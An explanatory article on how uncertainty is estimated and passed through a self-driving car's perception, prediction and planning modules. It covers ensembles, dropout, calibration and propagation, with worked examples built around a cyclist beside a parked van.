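# How uncertainty travels through a self-driving car's decisions, and whether it makes the car cautious

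## The driving pipeline and the kinds of uncertainty in it

A self-driving car's software does some or all of the steering, braking and accelerating. Researchers call the car whose decisions are under discussion the ego vehicle. Its software works from estimates, for example that the shape ahead is a cyclist, that the cyclist is 40 m away, and that the cyclist will keep to the kerb. Any of these can be wrong, and engineers call the doubt about them uncertainty. Whether uncertainty makes the car drive more carefully depends on which parts of the software measure it and whether the measurement reaches the part that chooses the speed.

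### From sensors to brakes

The classical design divides the work among modules that run one after another. Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) supply raw data, which a localisation module compares with a map to find the self-driving car's position. The perception module then detects the objects in each frame, assigns each a class, such as car or pedestrian, and tracks them from frame to frame to estimate their speed and heading. The prediction module forecasts where each object will go over the next several seconds. The planner then chooses a path and a speed for the self-driving car, and the controller turns that plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes this design as easy to debug because engineers can improve or replace one module at a time. The design's weakness is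 that nobody can write rules for every rare situation.

The modules exchange fairly sparse summaries, typically a list of boxes with positions, speeds and labels, so a mistake in an early summary becomes an input to every later module. Wang, Lavoie and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy*, point out that the planner receives perception errors combined with the predictor's own, yet predictors are usually benchmarked as if perception were flawless. They add that a better predictor does not necessarily make the car drive better.

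End-to-end driving is a response to this problem. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to any system whose training optimises the whole mapping from inputs to a driving action, a trajectory or a plan. These systems vary greatly in how much of the old chain they keep. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) notes that some methods leave out perception and prediction as separate steps, while others learn them as side tasks. Tesla's Full Self-Driving V12, released in 2024, is close to the first kind. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe it as a single neural network from camera input to vehicle actuation. UniAD, a research system from 2023, keeps detection, tracking, mapping, prediction and planning as recognisable parts but trains them to improve the final plan.

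The system in Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) also lies in between. Training signals flow through the whole model, but the model still produces explicit objects and road elements, and a separate onboard layer checks the trajectories it generates. NVIDIA runs an end-to-end stack beside a second, safety-certified stack for perception and planning. Companies disagree about how much explicit structure a car needs. A Waymo vice president told Axios that pure end-to-end systems do not meet the company's safety bar at its scale, while Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are pursuing them. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) also observes that the standards Waymo favours suit a company with Waymo's head start.

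A network's outputs matter as much as its architecture for uncertainty. Guan and colleagues note that a network that outputs only a steering angle and a throttle value has little room to express uncertainty. It has more room if it outputs several candidate trajectories with probabilities. A jointly trained system can still include explicit uncertainty estimates, but somebody has to design them in. Otherwise, uncertainty about a cyclist, for example, may be encoded in the network's internal values in a form that neither engineers nor safety checks can read.

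### A cyclist beside a van

Suppose the ego vehicle drives along a city street at 15 m/s (54 km/h). Its sensors pick up what may be a cyclist 40 m ahead, beside a parked van. Half a second passes before the brakes act, and they then slow the car at 6 m/s². The stopping distance is the distance covered during the delay plus the braking distance, v²/(2a):

15 × 0.5 + 15² / (2 × 6) = 7.5 + 18.75 = 26.25 m

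So the car needs about 26 m to stop and has 40 m. It comes to rest 3 s after the detection, 13.75 m short of the cyclist if the cyclist has not moved. At 15 m/s the car covers 13.75 m in about 0.9 s, so it could continue at full speed for that long, collecting more sensor data, and still stop before hitting the cyclist.

The result is sensitive to the inputs. With gentler braking at 3 m/s², the car would need 45 m, so a comfortable stop is already impossible. At 10 m/s, the original braking would stop the car in about 13 m, roughly half the distance for two thirds of the speed, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. A modest early slowdown therefore leaves much more room. If the true distance is 30 m rather than the estimated 40 m, the car has lost most of its calculated spare room.

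### What is in doubt, and why

State uncertainty is doubt about an object's current position, speed, class or existence. The shape by the van could be a rider or a bicycle leaning against the van. If it is a rider, the rider could be 38 m or 43 m away.

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or chance in the world, and more training data would not remove it. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, brought the term into deep learning for images. In their street scenes, this uncertainty was higher at the edges of objects and for objects far from the camera, where a pixel carries little usable information. What people will do next is also partly a matter of chance. Shao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction and Application in Planning for Autonomous Driving*, separate short-term uncertainty, such as a slight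 wobble in a driver's control or noise in a measurement, from long-term uncertainty, where a road user has several distinct courses open. For example, the cyclist may wobble by 20 cm, but may also either wait behind the van or swing out around it, and the car could not determine which from any amount of data on past cyclists.

Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and the right data would reduce it. Kendall and Gal show a case in which their model fails to mark a footpath; epistemic uncertainty is high there, but aleatoric uncertainty is not. The equivalent beside the van would be a cargo bicycle with a rain canopy, if the training set had only ordinary bicycles. The detector can get it wrong even when the view is perfectly clear.

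These terms are meant to overlap, since "state uncertainty" describes what is uncertain and "aleatoric" and "epistemic" describe why. An uncertain distance estimate can come from a noisy sensor (aleatoric), a poorly trained detector (epistemic), or both.

A single probability doesn't show why someone is uncertain. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates this with a coin. Someone who knows the coin is fair gives heads a probability of one half, and so does someone who knows nothing about the coin. If both must bet immediately, the difference may not matter, and some Bayesians argue that it never does. It matters when a decision-maker can postpone the decision or gather more information. A car can do this more often than most classifiers because it can slow down and look again, though at full speed beside the van it has less than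 a second to do so.

### Why the line moves

In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, a paper on engineering risk, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatoric if not. The label therefore depends on the modeller's options rather than on anything in the street itself.

Sensors are one such option. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes of points that overlap when the model has only one measurement, so some points stay ambiguous however many examples it trains on. A second measurement separates the classes. Similarly, a camera at dusk may be unable to tell a cyclist from a bollard, while a lidar return from the same object resolves the ambiguity. Waymo told Axios that visibility was far better with cameras, lidar and radar together than with any of them missing. But Hüllermeier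 and Waegeman note that a model with more inputs needs more data to fit, so epistemic uncertainty tends to rise as aleatoric uncertainty falls.

Whether more data can reduce a predictor's error also depends on the type of model. A predictor that assumes every cyclist holds a constant speed and direction can only treat a swerve around a parked van as noise, however many swerves it is trained on. A richer predictor, with parked vehicles among its inputs, can learn when swerves happen. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) describes this general pattern, in which noise under one model becomes explainable variation under another. According to *Position* (2025), researchers disagree about how to classify the simpler model's error. Some count it as aleatoric because no amount of data removes it within that class of model, while others count it as epistemic because a better class of model would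 remove it.

In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) proves that the textbook definition of epistemic uncertainty, as whatever more data would remove, fails if "more data" means more of the same. In Young's construction, all the training examples come from one situation, where outcomes are fair coin flips and carry no information about a certain hidden fact. In a second situation, the outcome equals the hidden fact. The model's uncertainty about the second situation is one full bit, all of it epistemic, because anyone who knew the hidden fact could predict the outcome. No number of further examples from the first situation reduces that uncertainty, but one example from the second removes it. Similarly, if a fleet records only dry streets in daylight, doubling the footage may do little to reduce a model's uncertainty about cyclists in snow at night, while recording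 on a few winter evenings may reduce it a lot.

The terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" therefore have a definite meaning only for a given set of sensors, type of model and supply of data. A claim that a system "measures its epistemic uncertainty" is incomplete without these details.

### Beliefs, plans and tests

A belief, in the technical sense, is a probability distribution over the possible states of the scene, given everything observed so far. For the shape by the van, it might assign a probability of 0.7 to a cyclist and 0.3 to a bicycle with no rider, with a distribution over positions for each.

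A covariance matrix describes such a spread. Its diagonal entries are the variances in each direction, and its off-diagonal entries measure how much errors in different directions vary together. If the estimated position has a standard deviation of 2 m along the road and 0.5 m across it, and the errors are unrelated, the diagonal entries are 4 and 0.25 m² and the others are zero. The corresponding ellipse is stretched along the road, because it is fairly clear which side of the van the cyclist is on but not how far away the cyclist is. Shao and colleagues' network outputs an expected position and a covariance matrix for every future time step.

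The planning horizon is the length of time a plan covers, often 3 to 8 s. The emergency stop beside the van takes 3 s, so the shortest of these horizons only just covers it.

A planner may ignore the belief and plan as if the single best estimate were the truth, which is called certainty equivalence. *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2017) gives an example in which an oncoming car is about to turn across the ego vehicle's path. Perception misses both the car's flashing indicator and its position in the turning lane. If perception passes on only its best guesses, the predictor gets no evidence of a turn, but with probabilities the planner can allow for one even though the best guesses are still wrong.

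That remedy works only if the probabilities are somewhat trustworthy. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a detector is well calibrated, about 70% of the shapes to which it assigns a 0.7 chance of being a cyclist should turn out to be cyclists. Calibration is a property of large groups of cases, so a detector could be well calibrated on average while being overconfident at dusk and underconfident at noon.

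Tests of the whole system come in two main forms. An open-loop test compares the system's plans with a recorded drive, so the plans never affect what happens next. In a closed-loop test, run in simulation or on a road, the car's actions do. Open-loop tests are repeatable and need few resources, but they measure how closely a plan resembles what one human driver did on one occasion. If the recorded driver passed the van at 14 m/s, a plan that slows to 8 m/s scores as an error, even if it is a good plan. Guan and colleagues stress that open-loop tests cannot show whether a system recovers from its own mistakes. Closed-loop simulation can, although simulated traffic and sensor data may differ from real traffic and data. As a compromise, some benchmarks score plans on real sensor recordings in which the other road users do not react.

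### Uncertain, cautious and safe

A car is uncertain when its software spreads probability over several possibilities. It acts cautiously when it drives slower, leaves wider gaps, brakes earlier or asks for help. It is safe when it causes little harm, over many drives, to people inside and outside it. Each needs different evidence: forecasts checked against outcomes for uncertainty, speeds and gaps for caution, and collisions and injuries for safety. Uncertainty doesn't necessarily make a car cautious, and caution doesn't necessarily make it safe.

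Uncertainty doesn't necessarily make the car cautious. If the detector gives a 0.4 probability that there is a cyclist beside the van, a planner using certainty equivalence treats the most likely case, "no cyclist", as certain. The car therefore stays at 15 m/s, even if the 0.4 is perfectly calibrated.

Caution can also do harm. If the ego vehicle is travelling at 30 m/s on a motorway and brakes to a halt at 6 m/s² because of a plastic bag, it will be hit by a driver following 30 m behind at the same speed who takes 1.5 s to react and then brakes equally hard. Both cars need the same braking distance, but the follower covers 45 m before starting to brake, which is 15 m more than the gap. Hively (2026), in *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*, reports that some robotaxi riders have experienced sudden stops. Guan and colleagues describe a related fault, in which planners that put too much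 weight on avoiding collisions in the next moment may freeze or crawl.

A car can also be safe without slowing. Suppose the shape by the van is a picture of a bicycle on the van's side. If the detector correctly identifies it as a picture, and its confidence is well founded, the car can pass at 15 m/s without endangering a cyclist. But confidence doesn't guarantee that the detector is right. In the first fatal crash of an assisted driving system, in 2016, the perception system mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky.

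## How a model estimates what it does not know

When a detector gives a 0.7 probability that the shape by the van is a cyclist, the number comes from a simple last step. The network computes a raw score for each class, which engineers call a logit, and a fixed formula turns the scores into probabilities. A network can also learn to output a variance with each position estimate. Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Query2Uncertainty*, train a 3D object detector this way. If the network estimates a position x̂ with variance σ², and the true position is x₀, the training penalty is

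(x̂ − x₀)² / (2σ²) + ½ log σ²

A small variance makes errors count more, because it divides the squared error, while a large variance increases the second term. For an error of a given size, the total penalty is lowest when σ² equals the squared error. The network therefore learns to output large variances for the kinds of object it often misplaced in training.

Both outputs require almost no extra computation at run time, but they mostly reflect aleatoric uncertainty. If the training set had no cargo bicycles with rain canopies, training did nothing to make either output sensible for one, and the network may give the wrong class a probability of 0.99. Estimating epistemic uncertainty requires an additional step, which is to compare either several networks that fit the same data with each other or the new input with the training data.

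### Running several networks

The weights of a neural network are the numbers that training adjusts. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed value for each. Engineers choose a broad prior distribution, and Bayes' rule combines it with the training data to give a posterior distribution, which favours weights that fit the data. To make a prediction, the software draws several sets of weights from the posterior, runs the network with each set and averages the outputs. The outputs are similar if the training data determine the answer, but they scatter if many different weights fit the data and give different answers for the new input. This scatter is a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

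Nobody can compute this posterior exactly for a network of useful size. *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues, 2019) compared three approximations in a simulated car. One, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, collects samples as it moves step by step through the space of possible weights. It assumes nothing about the posterior's shape, and its samples converge to the posterior given enough steps. Another, mean-field variational inference, fits a separate bell curve to each weight, which is faster but cruder.

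Monte Carlo dropout, the third approximation, needs the fewest changes to an existing network. Dropout randomly switches off some of the network's units at each training step. Gal and Ghahramani showed in 2016 that leaving it on after training amounts to sampling from an approximate posterior. The software runs the same input through the network several times, with different units off each time, and takes the mean and spread of the outputs. In *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026), each pass predicts a whole trajectory, and the passes together give a mean position and a covariance matrix for each future time step.

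For a deep ensemble, engineers train several networks on the same data, each from different random starting weights, and measure how much their outputs differ. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed the method in 2017, and many researchers regard it as the gold standard, according to *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation* (2026). A sub-ensemble needs less computation because its members share the encoder that turns an image into internal features and differ only in the decoders that label those features.

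### Splitting the uncertainty in two

Given several predictions, two standard formulas separate an aleatoric part from an epistemic part. For a quantity such as distance, the formula is

total variance = average of the members' variances + variance of the members' means

Suppose five networks place the cyclist at 36, 38, 40, 42 and 44 m, each with a variance of 4 m². The average variance, 4 m², is the aleatoric estimate. The variance of the five means, (16 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 16) / 5 = 8 m², is the epistemic estimate. The total is 12 m², a standard deviation of about 3.5 m, compared with 2 m for any single network.

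For classes, the usual measure is entropy, which is larger the more evenly a distribution spreads its probability. For a yes-or-no question with probability p, the entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). That is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and 0 bits when the answer is certain. The epistemic part is the mutual information between the answer and the choice of model:

mutual information = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the predictions

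Suppose all five models treat the evidence as evenly balanced and give a 0.5 chance that the object is a cyclist. The average prediction is 0.5, with an entropy of 1 bit. Each model's own prediction also has an entropy of 1 bit, so the mutual information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

Suppose the five models instead give 0.01, 0.01, 0.5, 0.99 and 0.99. The average is still 0.5 and its entropy is still 1 bit. A prediction of 0.01 or 0.99 has an entropy of only about 0.08 bits, so the average entropy is (4 × 0.08 + 1) / 5 ≈ 0.26 bits, and the mutual information is about 0.74 bits. Four of the predictions are nearly certain, and two of those four must be wrong. A planner that receives only the average cannot distinguish this case from the one in which all five models give 0.5.

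### Estimates from a single pass

Evidential networks estimate epistemic uncertainty in a single run. They output the parameters of a distribution over class probabilities, usually a Dirichlet distribution, instead of one probability per class. The parameters behave like counts of past cases. Counts of 2 for "cyclist" and 2 for "no cyclist" give an average probability of 0.5 with a wide spread, while counts of 200 and 200 give the same average with a narrow spread. *Von Mises Based Uncertainty Quantification for Closely Spaced Automotive Radar Targets* (2026) describes a similar output for continuous quantities, such as the direction of a radar target. It adds both kinds of output to an existing network by replacing only the final layers.

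A training label records what the object was, but not how wide the spread should be. Engineers control the spread by adding a term to the training penalty and choosing its strength. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024) compared the resulting spreads with a reference distribution and found that they depended heavily on this strength at every sample size tried. The absolute size of an evidential score therefore means little, though the score might still rank inputs from more to less familiar.

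Density methods measure how far an input lies from the training data. *OCCUQ* (Heidrich, Beemelmanns and colleagues, 2025) runs the whole training set through the trained network once and collects the features just before the output layer. It then fits a bell-shaped distribution to each class's features. At run time, the software computes how probable a new input's features are under these distributions, and a low value signals an unfamiliar input. The method fails if the network gives an unfamiliar object the same features as an ordinary one. Heidrich and colleagues constrain the final layers so that small input changes cannot produce large feature changes, but they only assume that the rest of the network keeps different inputs apart.

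### Cost and quality on driving data

Heidrich and colleagues also measured the computing resources each method needs. Their network uses six cameras to label each half-metre cube of space around the car. They tested whether each method gave higher uncertainty to images with simulated corruptions, such as fog, snow or missing cameras, than to clean images. They scored each method by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen corrupted scene receives a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen clean one, so 50% is chance.

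| Method | Time per frame | Memory | AUROC, whole scene corrupted | AUROC, front camera only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, entropy of its output | 0.42 s | 7.1 GB | 54% | 50% |
| Feature density | 0.45 s | 7.1 GB | 80% | 58% |
| Dropout, 5 passes | 2.11 s | 7.1 GB | 63% | 51% |
| Ensemble of 3 | 1.26 s | 21.3 GB | 68% | 54% |
| Ensemble of 5 | 2.11 s | 35.5 GB | 70% | 55% |

At 15 m/s a car travels about 7 m in 0.45 s and about 32 m in 2.11 s, which is more than the 26 m it needs to stop beside the van. A production system would use faster networks and could run ensemble members in parallel on extra hardware, but five networks would still need about five times the computation of one. The most worrying result is in the last column, where even the best method was only slightly better than chance when a single camera was at fault.

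The ensembles did have the most accurate labels. *VOLTA* (2026) summarises earlier comparisons, mostly outside driving, in which ensembles beat dropout on calibration, performance on unfamiliar data and separating the two kinds of uncertainty. Ensembles are harder to use for object detection because each member outputs its own list of boxes, and the software must work out which boxes belong to the same object before it can measure disagreement. When Beemelmanns and colleagues tried six-member ensembles on nuScenes, a large set of urban driving recordings, the matching step merged neighbouring objects in crowded scenes, such as rows of traffic cones. The camera detector's standard accuracy score fell from 38 to 33, and its probabilities were slightly worse calibrated than a single network's.

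*GroupEnsemble* (2026) reduces the computation an ensemble needs by running its members side by side within one detector. On three datasets it performed about as well as dropout, and a hybrid of the two beat full ensembles on some measures with much less computation.

*Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles* (Manchingal and colleagues, 2025) tests a different approach on a student racing car. It compares an ordinary network, an approximate Bayesian network and a random-set network, which can assign belief to a set of classes such as "medium or hard left". Each network had to classify the track ahead as one of seven types from a single camera image. The random-set network was right 76% of the time, the ordinary one 68% and the Bayesian one 57%. The random-set network's entropy, a measure of its uncertainty, also rose clearly on 268 ambiguous images, such as those of fallen cones, while the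 Bayesian network's entropy was moderate even on many ordinary images. The networks were trained on fewer than 750 images, so this ranking may not hold for networks trained on a large fleet's data.

For a simple decision, the choice of estimator may hardly matter. *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (2026) compares seven estimators, including dropout and a three-member ensemble, as triggers for a robot to act or defer to a human. When the thresholds were set so that each estimator triggered action equally often, all seven did so in nearly the same cases. However, the test used data that the models handled reasonably well, and the differences between estimators should matter most on unfamiliar data.

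### Measuring and repairing calibration

The standard measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. Engineers sort detections into bins by confidence, compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of its detections that were correct, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of detections. Suppose one bin holds 100 detections with an average confidence of 0.9, of which 70 are correct, and another holds 100 with an average confidence of 0.6, of which 60 are correct. The error is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.1.

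If 30% of all shapes are cyclists, a detector that gives every shape a 0.3 probability of being a cyclist has no calibration error, but it is useless because it can't tell cyclists from other shapes. Negative log-likelihood addresses this by giving each prediction a penalty of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to what actually happened. The penalty is 0.01 if the model gave the right answer a probability of 0.99, 0.69 if it gave 0.5, and 4.6 if it gave 0.01.

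Engineers can repair calibration after training without changing the network. Temperature scaling divides every logit by one number, the temperature, chosen to fit held-out examples. With a temperature of 2, a probability of 0.9 (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 0.75 (odds of 3 to 1). Isotonic regression learns a more flexible curve that maps raw confidence to observed frequency.

A correction learned on one kind of data may not fit another. Beemelmanns and colleagues applied isotonic regression separately to each class and reduced their camera detector's calibration error from 8.6% to 3.0% on ordinary nuScenes images. On artificially corrupted images, the same correction reduced the error only from 13.0% to 7.4%. The correction depends only on the confidence and the class, so for a given class it adjusts a confidence of 0.9 the same way in heavy snow as on a clear day.

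Both groups tried to solve this by making the correction stronger when the feature density is low. Beemelmanns and colleagues reduced the error on corrupted images only slightly, from 7.4% to 7.2%, but reduced it more, from 5.1% to 3.6%, for a detector calibrated in Boston and tested in Singapore. Heidrich and colleagues cut the error on corrupted images from 3.5% to 1.7%.

The same problem affects cut-offs on an uncertainty score. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, chose cut-offs for a four-member lidar ensemble in clear weather and applied them in rain. The score's AUROC, which measures how well it separates correct from wrong detections, was about the same in rain. Yet the average share of wrong detections among those accepted rose from 9% to 17%, partly because the detector made more mistakes in rain. A good AUROC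 therefore does not show that a cut-off chosen in clear weather is still safe in rain.

The evidence for this is thin, as Patel and Jung stress. They had only 24 rainy recordings, and frames from the same recording resemble each other. To show with 95% confidence that the share of wrong detections is below 1%, an engineer needs at least 299 independent recordings with no accepted errors, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. The nuScenes validation set has 150 recordings across all weather conditions.

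### Agreeing and wrong

Disagreement between models reveals an error only if the models make different errors. Five networks trained on footage without canopied cargo bicycles may all give a 0.98 probability of "no cyclist" when shown one. Their mutual information is then 0 bits, the same as if they were right.

*Position* shows that such a shared error can also be mistaken for aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose the true measurement noise has a variance of 1 m², and every member places distant cyclists 3 m too close. During training, the networks learn a variance that covers both the noise and the shared error, about 1 + 3² = 10 m². The variance formula counts all of it as aleatoric, and the epistemic estimate is zero because the members agree. An engineer would wrongly conclude that better training could not help. *Position* demonstrates the effect on artificial data, where every member of a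 deep ensemble smoothed over a rapidly changing curve in a region with almost no noise.

The spread between models is also too small for other reasons. Ensemble members usually share one training set and differ only in their random starts, so their disagreement doesn't reflect how much their predictions would change with different training data. Mean-field variational inference ignores correlations between weights and tends to cover only part of the posterior. *Position* cites work in which the epistemic uncertainty of Bayesian networks collapsed as the networks grew, even though a larger network has more ways to fit the same data.

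Beemelmanns and colleagues measured this shortfall by comparing the stated coverage of each method's position intervals with the share of true positions inside them. Their error measure is zero when the two match and 50% when the intervals never contain the true position. Dropout scored 36% and the ensemble 29%, mostly because their intervals were too narrow. The variance that a single network learned to output scored about 4%. An ensemble's spread on its own is therefore a poor basis for a safety margin around an object.

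### Objects that never appear

All these estimates apply only to objects the model has detected. If the detector produces no box for a cyclist, there is no probability or variance to adjust. In *ObjectTransforms for Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction in Vision-Based Perception for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), an uncertainty cut-off removed about 32% of false detections while keeping 95% of correct ones, but no such cut-off can restore an object that the detector missed.

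Such misses are common in research systems. Patel and Jung's ensemble kept a box only if at least three of its four members detected it, and the remaining boxes matched 86% of the labelled cars in KITTI, an older driving dataset, and 40% in nuScenes. The nuScenes figure includes very distant and hidden cars, and the networks received only about half of their normal training, so it doesn't indicate how well a commercial car would perform. It does show how requiring agreement can discard an object that one or two members detected.

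Tracking covers short gaps in detection by remembering objects from earlier frames. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) analyses a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The car's tracker drops an object after nine missed detections in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. During those five frames, the car has no record of the vehicle ahead, so it has no uncertainty estimate for it.

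One remedy is a separate monitor. Keser and Knoll (2026), in *LFA*, train a small network on a detector's internal features to predict whether the current image contains at least one missed object. Across two detectors and two driving datasets, the network's AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.91, compared with 0.70 to 0.85 for a monitor that used only the detector's confidence scores. The network adds less than a millisecond of processing time. At the chosen alarm level, it failed to flag between 3% and 21% of the images with a missed object. It gives the planner one warning for the whole image, which does not show where the missed object may be.

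### What the usual tests measure

Researchers usually evaluate an epistemic score by testing whether it is high on inputs unlike the training data (out-of-distribution inputs), as in Heidrich and colleagues' comparison. Another common test is active learning, in which the score selects the examples people label next. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) argues that neither test matches what the scores estimate.

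Mutual information and the variance of the means estimate regret, which is how much worse the model's prediction for an input is than the best possible prediction for it. Regret excludes unavoidable error due to chance. The best score for out-of-distribution detection is the input's probability under the unfamiliar source divided by its probability under the familiar one. This score does not depend on how good the model's prediction is. A bright pink car may be very unusual and still get a perfect prediction, in which case it should have a high out-of-distribution score and no regret. In active learning, the best example to label is the one that would most improve the retrained model's average performance across all inputs. A very rare vehicle may have high regret, yet labelling it could do little for average performance.

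Paplhám and colleagues checked whether the difference matters in practice by ranking 14 methods on each task. Measuring regret requires the true probabilities, so they used images that many people had labelled, including a set of 10,000 small photographs with about 50 labels each. On that set, the ranking by regret correlated weakly with the rankings on the other tasks: 0.18 for out-of-distribution detection with similar images, 0.04 for detection with very different images, and 0.18 for active learning. Repeating the regret test with differently initialised networks gave a correlation of 0.93, so random variation does not explain the disagreement. On a set of face photographs, the correlations between regret and out-of-distribution detection were higher, at 0.64 and 0.47 for the two kinds of unfamiliar image.

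None of these datasets shows traffic, and the reference probabilities come from human labellers, who can share mistakes too. But the theoretical argument does not depend on the dataset. For driving, it means that an AUROC of 80% on corrupted scenes is evidence that feature density can recognise bad images. A separate test is needed to show whether it also identifies the objects that the model gets wrong. Paplhám and colleagues recommend that researchers state which decision an uncertainty estimate should support and evaluate it for that decision.

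Michelmore and colleagues had done something similar in 2019. Their network, trained only in clear midday weather, steered a simulated car directly from a small greyscale camera image. They point out that averaging can be dangerous, because if the network rates swerving left and swerving right as equally good ways around an obstacle, the average steering angle points straight at it. So they measured decision confidence, the probability that a newly sampled set of weights would steer within a small margin of the chosen angle. Below 0.7 the car slowed and alerted the operator, and below 0.6 it braked and signalled the operator to take over. High mutual information also slowed the car.

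The car started 40 m from a stationary vehicle. In unfamiliar conditions, the network trained with variational inference crashed the car in every run without uncertainty warnings and avoided a crash in about 90% of runs with them. In familiar conditions, it never stopped the car to request help. The result is encouraging but narrow, because Michelmore and colleagues set the warning thresholds after seeing how uncertainty rose near the obstacle in earlier runs. It does not show whether high uncertainty predicts crashes more generally.

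In another test, without warnings, the car had to take the first exit of a roundabout in several kinds of weather. The variational network stayed within the safe area in 91% of runs, the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo network in 77% and the dropout network in 58%. Dropout was the only method with a perfect score in its training conditions, but it failed badly in rain. A better estimate of uncertainty did not by itself make the car drive better, since Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is in principle the most faithful approximation to the posterior, yet its steering varied so much that the car often left the safe area.

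## Passing uncertainty from perception to prediction

An uncertainty estimate can affect the car's driving only if the next module has an input for it. *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2017 proposal by Rowan McAllister and colleagues, argues that every module should take probability distributions as inputs and produce them as outputs. Robotics researchers had worked on probabilistic outputs for years but much less on probabilistic inputs.

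### A missed indicator light

In the proposal's example, perception misses that an oncoming car is indicating and is in the turning lane. In a Bayesian pipeline, perception passes on the probabilities that the car exists, that it is indicating and that it is in the turning lane. The predictor uses all three to compute how likely the car is to block the road.

Some invented numbers show the size of the effect. Suppose perception gives a probability of 0.4 that the indicator is flashing and 0.45 that the car is in the turning lane, and treats the two as independent. Suppose also that cars turn 95% of the time when both are true, 50% when only one is, and 2% when neither is. The probability of a turn is then

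0.18 × 0.95 + 0.49 × 0.5 + 0.33 × 0.02 ≈ 0.42

Both best guesses are "no", so a predictor that receives only best guesses puts the probability at 0.02.

The example is a thought experiment, and the proposal has practical difficulties. McAllister and colleagues note that the uncertainties from some methods, including ensembles, may not combine meaningfully across modules, and that each module's approximation errors may accumulate. They wanted Bayesian deep learning in every module so that engineers could train the whole chain together, although separate modules are easier to validate.

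### What a best estimate leaves out

Most trackers keep a covariance matrix for each object's position and speed. If the predictor receives only the best estimate, it treats a cyclist who has been in plain view for three seconds the same as one detected once behind a van.

Predictors use an object's class label to determine how it can move. Trajectron++, a predictor from 2020, has separate network components for each class. Ivanovic, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty*, show that its forecast for a car becomes far more spread out when perception labels the car a pedestrian. This could abruptly change the self-driving car's plan. If perception passes on only the top label, a drop in the probability of "car" from 51% to 49% is enough to cause such a jump.

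Perception systems usually discard doubt about whether an object exists by applying a confidence cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.5, the system drops a possible cyclist that scores 0.45 from the predictor's input, but passes on one that scores 0.55 as if it were certainly there.

Maps raise the same problem. Many self-driving cars carry a detailed map made in advance, but newer systems draw one from their cameras as they drive. When parked cars hide a kerb, the system may draw it in the wrong place, and the predictor may then forecast that a car will drive off the road. Wang and colleagues say the design of the interfaces between modules is one of the main problems researchers must revisit before predictors work well in real vehicles.

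### Why adding the covariance was not enough

*Propagating State Uncertainty Through Trajectory Forecasting* (Ivanovic, Lin and colleagues, 2021) argues that giving the predictor the tracker's covariance as an extra input is not enough to remedy lost position uncertainty. According to the paper, the extra input alone does not change how uncertain the forecasts are, because of the way researchers train predictors.

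Training usually maximises the log-likelihood of the recorded future position. For one coordinate and a Gaussian forecast, this means minimising the same penalty that detectors use to learn a variance, (x̂ − x₀)² / (2σ²) + ½ log σ².

If the forecast misses by 1 m and has a standard deviation of 1 m, the penalty is 0.5. If the network misses the training example by only 0.1 m and shrinks the standard deviation to 0.1 m, the penalty falls to −1.8. With a perfect fit, the penalty falls without limit as the standard deviation approaches zero, whatever covariance the tracker supplied. But if the network keeps the 0.1 m standard deviation in a new scene and misses by 1 m, the penalty is 47.7. With enough fresh data, the correct spread would give the highest log-likelihood, so the network learns too small a standard deviation when it is flexible enough to fit its training examples too closely.

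Ivanovic and colleagues therefore added a second term to the training objective. It compares the forecast with a Gaussian centred on the recorded future position, whose covariance is the tracker's. Their measure of the difference is the Bhattacharyya distance, which for one coordinate is

(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (4(σ₁² + σ₂²)) + ½ log[(σ₁² + σ₂²) / (2σ₁σ₂)]

The first part grows as the centres move apart and the second as the widths diverge. Suppose the centres coincide and the tracker's standard deviation is 1 m. A forecast with a standard deviation of 1 m has a distance of zero. Forecasts with standard deviations of 0.1 m and 10 m both have a distance of 0.81, because the measure gives the same distance for a forecast that is ten times too narrow as for one that is ten times too wide. The narrow forecast might reasonably be considered worse for planning, and Ivanovic and colleagues leave open the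 use of an asymmetric measure.

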